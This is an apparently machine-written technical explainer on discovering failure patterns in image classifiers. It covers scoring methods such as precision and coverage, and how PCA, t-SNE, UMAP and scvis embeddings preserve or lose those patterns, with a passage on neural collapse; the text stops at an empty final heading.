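# Two-dimensional embeddings for finding image-model failures, and when to merge groups of failures

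## Failure patterns, learned representations and how a candidate group is scored

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "collapsed lung". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still fail on a particular kind of image, and since the late 2010s researchers have built methods for finding such kinds of images when nobody has labelled them beforehand. Some of these methods, and several interactive tools for analysts, plot every image as a point on a plane, with similar images close together, to find regions where errors are concentrated.

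### How an average hides a failure

Accuracy over a whole test set is an average in which common kinds of image count for more than rare ones. Suppose 5% of the test images are of one kind, and a classifier gets 40% of those and 97% of the rest right. Overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.97, or about 94%. A developer who sees only that figure cannot tell this classifier from one that is right 94% of the time on every kind of image.

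*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The network's overall AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who reviewed the mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected these easier cases, in patients who were already being treated and for whom a missed diagnosis matters least.

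Sometimes researchers know in advance which groups to compare. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), for example, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. More often the relevant attribute is missing from the records. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. Splitting the images by those attributes revealed no group with very low accuracy. Automatic grouping of the same images repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. *CIFA* (2026), a proposal for auditing face-analysis systems, cites evidence of demographic disparities in newer, large general-purpose models too.

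### Representations and confidence

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. The output of the second-to-last layer usually serves as the image's representation. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, it has 512 entries. The last layer converts the representation into a probability for each class. The network's confidence is the probability it assigns to the correct class, which gives more information than whether the prediction was right. For example, two zebra photographs with confidences of 0.55 and 0.99 are both classified correctly, but the first was much closer to being an error.

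Representations are useful for finding failures because similar inputs tend to have similar representations, a regularity central to the method in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022). If a network fails on zebras at night, the night-time zebras should lie near one another in the 512-dimensional space, and someone searching that space can find them without having thought of night-time in advance. To avoid depending on the network under study, some methods take their representations from a separate model, often one trained on images together with their captions.

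### What counts as a failure pattern

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the definition that the later scoring rules build on. Let $f$ be a classifier, $D$ a set of labelled images and $p$ a measure of performance, such as accuracy or recall (the share of a class's images that the classifier finds). A failure pattern, or "blindspot" in their vocabulary, is a coherent set of images $\Psi \subset D$ for which

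$$p(f,\Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi),$$

that is, performance on the set is much lower than on all the remaining images. Other authors write "error slice" or "underperforming slice" for the same thing.

The sign $\ll$ leaves open how much lower is much lower, and researchers fill the gap with a number of their own. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, required a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy for the networks that they trained; Plumb and colleagues required 20 points of recall in their experiments with photographs. There is also some disagreement about what to compare with. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it, which is close to the formula above. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe the traditional test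 as a comparison with the average over all images, the group itself included. For a rare pattern the choice hardly matters. For a common one it does, because if the pattern makes up a share $s$ of the images, then

$$p(f,D) - p(f,\Psi) = (1-s)\,\bigl[p(f,D\setminus\Psi) - p(f,\Psi)\bigr].$$

A pattern that covers half of a class and scores 30 points below the other half is only 15 points below the class average. With a 20-point threshold, comparing the pattern with the average would therefore miss this broad failure, while comparing it with the remaining images would catch it.

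A group is coherent if its images share one description that people understand. Without this condition, anyone could collect all of a classifier's mistakes into one set and call it a failure pattern with zero accuracy. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out that no proper measure of coherence works without labels prepared in advance. As a substitute, they propose linking each image to its nearest neighbours in a representation, then counting how many links per image stay inside the group. On photographs of celebrities, this count rose whenever they narrowed a group, for instance from all blond people to blond men, whereas the group's variance sometimes moved the wrong way. But the count only measures closeness in a representation, and people may still be unable to name what the images in a tight group share. *Error Discovery by Clustering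 Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead uses "coherent" for groups whose predictions are wrong for the same reasons, which its method infers from the training images that influenced those predictions. Images of zebras at night could share a description and still be misclassified for several unrelated reasons.

### From representations to described groups

A discovery method takes a classifier and labelled images and returns candidate groups, which are sets of images that it proposes as failure patterns. The input images normally come from outside the training set. Networks fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu and colleagues note, so the few mistakes they make on it are a poor guide to their mistakes on new images.

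PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, is a convenient example because each step is simple. For each class, it computes every image's representation and reduces it to two coordinates with a technique related to t-SNE, a standard algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. It adds the confidence, multiplied by a weight, as a third coordinate. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, and each cloud becomes one candidate group. It chooses the number of clouds using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group of 40 images with 30 errors scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, compared with 5 for a group of 500 with 50 errors and 2 for a group of two images that are both wrong.

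Other methods change some of the steps. Domino groups the images in a representation shared by pictures and text. The Spotlight searches the space for a compact region with a high average loss, rather than dividing up the whole space. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. d'Eon and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, simply listing the images with the highest loss gave results that were hard to interpret and showed quirks of the data more than systematic problems with the model.

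In the last step, a person looks at the images in a group and writes down what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, argue that any practical use of the group depends on this description. A company that reads "the model misses stop signs in snow" can collect snowy photographs or keep its cars out of snowy regions, which it would not know to do from a folder of image files. Some methods have a language model write the description instead. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that the language model has no connection to the classifier's own computation and may misstate why the classifier fails.

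ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers for an image and a two-dimensional embedding reduces them to two, so images with quite different representations may land in the same spot, and the remaining information may not be enough to find failures. The groups are also ambiguous. Three groups full of errors may be three separate failures or one general failure that the grouping has split, and a single group may contain unrelated failures.

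### Scoring groups against known failures

To score a discovery method one has to know the right answer. Plumb and colleagues arranged this by training networks on computer-generated images with deliberately false labels for chosen kinds, so that they knew every failure pattern of every network. Write $P_1,\dots,P_M$ for the known patterns, $G_1,\dots,G_K$ for the candidate groups, and $|S|$ for the number of images in a set $S$. The precision of a group with respect to a pattern is the share of the group's images that lie in the pattern:

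$$\mathrm{prec}(G_k,P_m)=\frac{|G_k\cap P_m|}{|G_k|}.$$

The group belongs to the pattern if this share reaches a threshold $\lambda_p$. Coverage then asks how much of the pattern the method has found, and counts all the groups that belong to it together:

$$\mathrm{cov}(P_m)=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k:\,\mathrm{prec}(G_k,P_m)\ge\lambda_p}G_k\right)\cap P_m\right|}{|P_m|}.$$

The pattern is covered if this reaches a second threshold, $\lambda_r$. The definition uses the union because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.8 for generated images and to 0.5 for photographs, where the task is harder.

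Take a pattern of 100 images and three candidate groups that do not overlap.

| Group | Images | Of these, in the pattern | Precision | Share of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 45% |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0.89 | 40% |
| C | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 15% |

At thresholds of 0.8, A and B belong to the pattern and C does not. Neither A nor B covers the pattern alone, but together they contain 85 of its 100 images, which is enough to cover it. The other 15 images are in C, and they don't count toward coverage because a person who looked at C would find as many irrelevant images as relevant ones. The union counts each image once, so if A and B had shared ten of the pattern's images, coverage would have been 75% and the pattern would have counted as missed.

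Two rates sum up a method's performance on one classifier. The discovery rate is the share of known patterns that it covers, and the false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no pattern ($\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise):

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{cov}(P_m)\ge\lambda_r\right],\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_m \mathrm{prec}(G_k,P_m)<\lambda_p\right].$$

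If the pattern in the table is the classifier's only failure pattern, the discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate over all three groups is one third. But Plumb and colleagues count false discoveries only among the top-ranked groups needed to reach the discovery rate, so C would count against the method only if it ranked above A or B. They could not compute the false discovery rate for ordinary photographs, because a group outside the planted patterns may still be a real failure. A group split evenly between two patterns has a precision of 0.5 for each, so at a threshold of 0.8 it is a false discovery, even though every image in it comes from a real failure.

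Earlier scoring was more lenient. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the ten images that a method placed most firmly in a group and counted how many came from the true pattern. By that measure, a group with ten correct images from a pattern of 100 can get a perfect score even if it misses the other 90. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the harm with an example in which a classifier fails on people with glasses, the method returns only men with glasses, and the analyst reports a gender bias that does not exist. They also require an absolute threshold for precision, because a group can easily beat chance on a rare pattern and still consist mostly of images that don't belong to it. In some published results, as few as one image in seven came from the true pattern.

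### Why a high error rate proves little

None of these formulas uses the candidate group's error rate, which is misleading even though it is easy to compute without knowing the true patterns. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. Given 200 such images, a method could return exactly the 20 that the classifier gets wrong. This group is coherent, and any analyst would describe it correctly, but its error rate is 100%, while the classifier's error rate on images of zebras with people is only 10%. Discovery methods are prone to this problem because they look for errors, and a group selected for its errors doesn't represent similar images well.

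A result from Bissoto and colleagues may be a real example. They found a group of 738 skin lesion images, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which the classifier's accuracy was 5%. Their grouping gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier had labelled all 738 lesions malignant, its accuracy would have been 17/738, or 2.3%, so the group could consist largely of false alarms that the method put together because the classifier had labelled them malignant. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which protects against chance results but not against this effect of grouping by prediction.

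Selecting coherent groups does not lower the error rate either. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, 20 images at a time, and asked them to describe each group and count the images that fitted the description. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on a fresh sample of images matching the description, and counted the description as correct if that accuracy was more than 20 points below the class average. The number of fitting images had almost no relation to the size of the accuracy gap (a rank correlation of 0.08). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for these two methods.

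Their test is sound because Johnson and colleagues chose the images in the fresh sample for their content, not for whether the classifier gets them right. Collecting the sample is laborious, because they ranked candidate images by similarity to each description and checked the best matches by hand. The study had 180 descriptions, including some for random sets of errors, and for 44 of the 180 they could not find even 15 images that fitted.

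## How a two-dimensional embedding is computed

PCA, UMAP, t-SNE and scvis can each reduce a representation to two coordinates, but they differ in what they discard. Domino uses PCA but keeps 128 dimensions. GEORGE, an earlier discovery method, uses UMAP, and the number of dimensions varies between datasets, according to Plumb and colleagues. PlaneSpot uses scvis, which takes part of its objective from t-SNE.

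None of the four methods uses the classifier's mistakes to compute the coordinates. An analyst colours the errors afterwards or, as in PlaneSpot, adds the classifier's confidence as an extra coordinate. Misclassified images therefore form a visible cluster only if their representations are similar and the method keeps them together.

Image $i$ has representation $x_i$ and two coordinates $y_i$. There are $n$ images, and $\|a-b\|$ is the straight-line distance between $a$ and $b$.

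### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a plain projection, like the shadow of an object on a wall. In *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, Pearson (1901) looked for the line or plane that minimises the sum of squared perpendicular distances from a cloud of points. He showed that the best-fitting line or plane passes through the average of the points, and that in three dimensions the best-fitting plane contains the cloud's two longest axes.

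Minimising those distances is the same as maximising the variance within the plane. By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the average equals its squared distance along the plane plus its squared perpendicular distance to the plane. The total is the same for every plane, so reducing the perpendicular part increases the part along the plane.

To compute the coordinates, one subtracts the average $\bar{x}$ from every representation and forms the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of each is the variance along it. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the two directions of greatest variance,

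$$y_i=\bigl(c_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x}),\; c_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\bigr).$$

The plot retains a fraction $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k\lambda_k$ of the variance. If 512 directions all had the same variance, two of them would retain 0.4% of the total, and the choice of plane would be arbitrary. Pearson already noted this case of failure.

Variance depends on both how many images differ and how much they differ. If a share $s$ of the images lies at a distance $\delta$ from the rest along some direction, the separation adds $s(1-s)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. This is 0.49 for 2% of the images at a distance of 5, but 1 for two equal halves at a distance of 2. Other things being equal, PCA picks the direction that separates the halves. A rare failure pattern can therefore be far from everything else in the representation and still not be visible in the plot.

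### t-SNE: affinities and perplexity

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is designed to keep neighbours together, rather than to project the representations onto a plane. The method, described in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), first converts the distances between representations into affinities, which measure how strongly two images count as neighbours. It then moves points around the plane until their affinities match the original ones as closely as possible.

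The affinity of image $j$ to image $i$ comes from a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ centred on $x_i$:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}g_{ik}},\qquad g_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the representations of the two images. The affinities $p_{j|i}$ sum to 1 over all $j$. Suppose an image has only three others, at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, they receive 81%, 18% and 1% of its affinity; with a width of 3, they receive 40%, 34% and 26%.

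The analyst does not set the widths directly. The setting is the perplexity,

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i},$$

which van der Maaten and Hinton interpret as the effective number of neighbours. An image that divides its affinity equally among $k$ others has a perplexity of exactly $k$. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 at the smaller width and almost 3 at the larger one. For each image, the algorithm searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. The width comes out small where images are dense and large where they are sparse, so every image has about as many effective neighbours as any other.

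The algorithm then averages the two directions of each pair into $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, which ensures that the affinities of every image, including outliers, sum to more than $1/2n$. If the algorithm instead used a single width and normalised over all pairs, an image far from all others would have only tiny affinities, and its position in the plane would hardly affect the result.

### The crowding problem

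SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, also used a bell curve for the affinities in the plane, and its plots tended to collapse towards the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton attribute this to a shortage of room in the plane, which they call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. If points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, then for every point within a distance $r$ of an image, there are 1,023 points between $r$ and $2r$ away, because doubling the radius multiplies the volume by $2^{10}$. In a plane, the ring between $r$ and $2r$ has only three times the area of the inner disc. A plot that shows small distances accurately therefore has to place most of the moderately distant points much too far out. In SNE, each of these points then exerts a slight pull inwards, and the pulls add up, crushing the points together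 and closing the gaps between groups.

*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example of 5,000 points in ten dimensions that form ten well-separated clusters, all the same distance apart. In the PCA plot, the clusters overlap heavily. Coda and colleagues also flattened each cluster separately, then arranged the flattened clusters to match the original distances as closely as they could. The clusters formed a ring of radius 4.40, but their average diameter was 7.32, so the ring had room for only about four of the ten without overlap.

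The remedy in t-SNE is to use a different curve in the plane, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{t_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}t_{kl}},\qquad t_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. The following values compare it with SNE's bell curve at a distance $d$, before division by the sum.

| Distance $d$ in the plane | t-SNE, $1/(1+d^2)$ | SNE, $e^{-d^2}$ |
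|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | $4\times10^{-44}$ |

To give a pair one hundredth of the maximum value, SNE has to place the two points 2.1 apart, and t-SNE about 10 apart. Moderate distances in the representation therefore become large distances on the plot, which leaves room for gaps. On the ten clusters of Coda and colleagues, t-SNE produced ten separate islands, some in a ring around the others. All ten clusters are equally far apart in the data, so it means nothing that some islands are closer together than others on the plot.

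### What the t-SNE objective penalises

The algorithm looks for coordinates that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The objective penalises separating similar images more than it penalises placing dissimilar images together. If two images are close neighbours, with $p_{ij}=0.01$, and the plot separates them so that $q_{ij}=0.001$, the pair adds 0.023 to the sum. If the plot instead puts two dissimilar images together, so that $p_{ij}=0.001$ and $q_{ij}=0.01$, the pair's own term is −0.0023. This mistake still increases the sum overall, because the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a larger value for this pair leaves less for the others, but the increase is small.

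The minimisation moves the points in small steps, as if a spring connected every pair. The spring pulls two points together if $p_{ij}>q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if $p_{ij}<q_{ij}$. Van der Maaten and Hinton started all points at random positions near the centre and took 1,000 steps. During the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by four. This is called early exaggeration, and it pulls groups into tight clumps that can still move past one another. The objective has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the plots varied little from run to run, and they preferred this weakness to using methods that have a unique solution but produce visibly worse plots.

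### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has an elaborate derivation from topology, but McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, also describe it as two operations on a graph, building it and drawing it. To build the graph, the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every image. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ has the weight

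$$a_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\|x_i-x_j\|-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and the algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ links sum to $\log_2 k$, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, whether it is at distance 0.5 in a dense region or at distance 8 in a sparse one. As $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ can differ, the algorithm merges them into $w_{ij}=a_{ij}+a_{ji}-a_{ij}a_{ji}$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6.

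To draw the graph, UMAP assigns each pair of points in the plane a strength $v_{ij}=1/(1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})$, which for $a=b=1$ is the curve of t-SNE before normalisation. It then reduces the mismatch

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term attracts linked images and the second repels unlinked ones. In practice, the program goes through the links repeatedly, using each with a probability equal to its weight. It moves one end of the link towards the other, then draws a few images at random and moves the same point away from them. This sampling makes UMAP fast because it doesn't have to go through all pairs. The weight is 0 for two images that just miss being neighbours and also for two that have nothing in common, so UMAP doesn't use the original distance between unlinked images. Any large-scale order in the plot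 comes from chains of neighbours and from the starting layout, which UMAP computes from the graph.

Analysts mostly adjust two settings, the number of neighbours $k$ and the minimum distance. The number of neighbours sets the scale. Small values preserve fine detail but tend to break the graph into pieces, while large values show the broad layout but average away anything smaller than the neighbourhood. The minimum distance determines how tightly points may pack in the plot, and the program fits $a$ and $b$ to it. Changing it alters how compact the same group appears, which matters to anyone who judges groups by eye or runs a clustering algorithm on the coordinates, although McInnes and colleagues regard the setting as essentially aesthetic.

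UMAP and t-SNE have more in common than their derivations suggest. Coda and colleagues cite work in which changing the strength of t-SNE's exaggeration produced a range of plots, including some like UMAP's. Plots made with more attraction show more of the connections between groups, while those made with less have more separate islands.

### scvis

Ding, Condon and Shah developed scvis to map cells by the activity of their genes (*Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models*, 2018). Plumb and colleagues chose it for PlaneSpot because finding cell types, like finding failure patterns, requires spotting potentially small groups of points in data with many dimensions.

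The method trains two neural networks together. The encoder takes a representation $x_i$ and outputs the centre and width of a small bell-shaped cloud in the plane, and scvis draws the point $z_i$ from that cloud. The decoder takes $z_i$ and outputs a probability distribution over representations, which should make the original $x_i$ likely. A pair of networks that compress and reconstruct in this way is an autoencoder. Its objective, for one image, is to maximise

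$$L_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_i\mid z_i)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)\right).$$

The first part is high when the decoder can recover the representation from two coordinates. The second part subtracts a penalty when the encoder's distribution differs from $p(z_i)$, a standard normal distribution centered at the origin.

On its own, this objective makes poor plots. Ding and colleagues explain that the networks tend to use the whole plane, since empty space would be wasted capacity, and the gaps between groups disappear. They therefore add the t-SNE mismatch, in the version without averaging over the two directions, and minimise

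$$-\sum_i L_i+\alpha\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\cdot|i}\,\|\,q_{\cdot|i}\right).$$

They set $\alpha$ to the number of entries in the input, because the reconstruction term grows with that number, and they set the perplexity to 10. Both terms contribute, since dropping either one made a simple classifier less accurate at identifying the type of new cells from their two coordinates, for most or all of the settings they tried.

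The reconstruction term makes scvis similar to PCA, which finds the plane from which a linear formula can best rebuild the data. Differences that affect many entries of the representation matter for rebuilding it, so this term favors plots that preserve the broad layout. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP has a term that does this. In ten runs on artificial data with one large cluster and five small ones close together, scvis arranged the clusters similarly each time, while their relative positions in t-SNE changed from run to run.

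The encoder also lets scvis place new inputs without recomputing the embedding. t-SNE optimises the coordinates themselves, $2n$ numbers for $n$ images, and produces no formula that turns a representation into a position. An analyst who collects fresh photographs to check a suspicious group has to add them to the old ones and run t-SNE again, which moves every point. scvis instead optimises the weights of the encoder, which can be applied to any input of the right length. Ding and colleagues trained it on 2,200 artificial points and then placed 22,000 new ones. A classifier that used the five nearest training points in the plane assigned 98% of the new points to the right cluster.

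This limitation applies to standard t-SNE but is not inherent in its objective, since parametric t-SNE trains a network to minimise that objective alone. UMAP also has a parametric version, which Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) describe in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, along with DensMAP, a variant designed to preserve density.

### How the four compare

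| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | scvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Same plot, apart from mirror images | Vary with the random start | Vary with random sampling | Vary with random training |
| Distances between far groups | Shortened, never lengthened | Almost no influence | Almost no influence | Some influence, through reconstruction |
| Dense and sparse groups | Spread survives along the two directions | Largely evened out | Largely evened out | Evened out by the t-SNE term |
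| Time for $n$ images | Proportional to $n$ | $n^2$, or $n\log n$ with approximation | About $n^{1.14}$ in practice | Proportional to the number of training steps |
| New images | Yes | No | Not in the original algorithm | Yes |

Fixing the random seed makes any of these programs repeat its plot exactly, but that plot is only one of many the program could produce. McInnes and colleagues compared plots of random subsets of a million-cell dataset with plots of the full dataset and found UMAP much more consistent than t-SNE.

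*Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) introduced the $n\log n$ version of t-SNE. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, UMAP took 87 seconds on a laptop, while an optimised program for this faster t-SNE took 1,450 seconds. On 4,645 cells, scvis took 24 minutes and the faster t-SNE took 29 seconds. On 1.3 million cells, scvis gave a reasonable plot in 33 minutes, while t-SNE had not finished after a day. PlaneSpot embeds images of a single class, so its datasets will usually be closer in size to the smaller cell dataset. UMAP's approximations can give poor layouts for datasets with fewer than about 500 points.

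Neighbourhood settings need attention when the failure pattern is rare. In a pattern of 12 images, each image has only 11 others from the pattern as possible neighbours. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must therefore give some of each image's affinity to images outside the pattern, and UMAP with 50 neighbours links each image to at least 39 images outside it. Training in scvis uses batches of 512, so a pattern of 50 images in a class of 5,000 contributes about five to a batch, too few for a perplexity of 10. The pattern's images can still appear together in the plot, because their links to other images may be weak. Lowering the settings can make sampling noise look like structure, as happened when McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with few neighbours on points drawn uniformly from a cube.

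### What an analyst may not read from the plots

Two images that lie close together in a PCA plot may be far apart in the representation if they differ mainly in directions the plot leaves out. Likewise, a dense patch may be two sparse groups that overlap only in the plot. But images far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the representation, because a projection cannot lengthen a distance.

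t-SNE and UMAP offer no such guarantee. The distance between two islands, their sizes and their position relative to a third may all fail to reflect the representation, although Coda and colleagues note that starting from the PCA coordinates can help with the layout. The axes have no meaning either, so being further to the right does not correspond to any property of the images. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one cannot always tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data cluster.

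Counting islands is risky for the same reasons. In van der Maaten and Hinton's plot of face photographs, the ten pictures of one person sometimes form two clusters, usually because the head is turned in some of them. The points in an island may also have nothing in common. Ding and colleagues scattered 200 outliers evenly around their artificial clusters, and t-SNE gathered them into several compact groups next to the real clusters. An analyst who saw such a group full of errors would look for a shared description that does not exist. In the scvis plot, the outliers stayed scattered.

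Distances in a scvis plot are still not to scale, because half of scvis's objective is that of t-SNE. PlaneSpot also rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 before clustering, which stretches one axis relative to the other and can let a single remote image squeeze the rest together. The encoder assigns a position to every input, including kinds of image that were absent from its training data. When Ding and colleagues applied an encoder trained on one set of retinal cells to a broader set, some cell types that were absent from the first set landed next to or on top of a type that was in it. scvis computes a likelihood for each point, and it was low for these cells, so an analyst who places new images in an old plot should check their likelihoods before treating them as members of the group where they land.

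## Which failures the representation keeps apart before any reduction

A failure pattern can be missing from a plot for two reasons. Either the representation doesn't distinguish its images from the rest of the class, or it does and the reduction loses the difference. No reduction can restore what the representation has discarded. If a classifier computes the same 512 numbers for a zebra at night as for a zebra by day, neither PCA nor scvis can separate them. The confidence that PlaneSpot adds as a third coordinate doesn't help, because the last layer computes it from the same 512 numbers.

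An analyst cannot tell from the plot alone whether a missing distinction was absent from the representation or lost in the reduction. Plumb and colleagues looked in scvis plots for failure patterns that other researchers had reported, and they could see nearly all of them. One exception was a failure on tiger cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An earlier discovery method, Barlow, had reported this failure in pictures other than close-ups of the face. Barlow takes its representation from a separate network, so the classifier's own representation may lack this distinction, or scvis may have lost it.

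If some images are labeled for the attribute, one can check the full representation directly by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from it and testing the classifier on new images. If the classifier succeeds but the plot doesn't show the pattern, the reduction has lost it. If the classifier fails, the evidence is weaker, because the representation may hold the distinction in a form that no linear rule can pick up.

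### What an accuracy gap guarantees

A classifier's own representation cannot lose a failure pattern entirely. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the prediction is a fixed function of the representation, so if the classifier's accuracy differs between two kinds of image, their representations must have different distributions.

The size of the gap sets a minimum for the separation. Suppose a class consists of two equally common kinds, A and B, with accuracies $a>b$. Someone who guesses "A" for every image that the classifier gets right, and "B" for every error, is correct for a share

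$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

of the images. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 this is 65%, compared with 50% for blind guessing, and 80% of the errors belong to B.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare patterns. If B makes up 5% of the class and the accuracies stay the same, B accounts for 17% of the errors. The argument also doesn't cover two failure patterns with equal accuracy. Their representations may coincide, in which case no plot of them can show that there are two patterns.

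### Why a classifier may discard differences within a class

The training loss uses only the class labels, so it doesn't reward a network for keeping night-time and daytime zebras apart. The last layer can separate zebras from other animals just as well if every zebra has the same representation.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks tend towards this state. Developers often continue training after a network classifies practically all its training images correctly, because the loss keeps falling. During this phase the representations of each class's training images draw together around the class average, which is part of what Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. A simple measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

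$$\frac{\text{average of }\|x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, $c(i)$ is the class of image $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of the class averages. If images typically lie 1 from their class average, and class averages lie 10 from the centre, the ratio is 0.01. At full collapse it is 0.

Papyan and colleagues observed the trend on seven datasets and three families of network, but the collapse was much more complete on some datasets than on others. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio in their experiments was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits and above 1 for ImageNet, the hardest dataset. A ratio above 1 means that the spread within classes was still larger than the spread between them.

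Those measurements used training images, which discovery methods normally avoid. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, and saw collapse on the training images but not on the test images. They also argue that full collapse onto the correct points is impossible for new images, because if it happened for training sets of every size, a network trained on ten images would classify new ones as well as any classifier could. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse even on training images when a ResNet-50 received the usual amount of training on CelebA (celebrity portraits) and Waterbirds (land and water birds against land and water backgrounds), two common test beds for hidden failures.

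Partial collapse can still do harm. In several experiments by Hui and colleagues, representations from networks with more collapse were less useful for a new task. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that collapse is weaker in intermediate layers, so an analyst who suspects such a loss can try an earlier layer. An earlier layer contains at least as much information as the layers computed from it, and the guarantee from the accuracy gap applies to it too. But it also contains more detail unrelated to the failure, which may dominate the distances between images.

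### Fine structure that survives collapse

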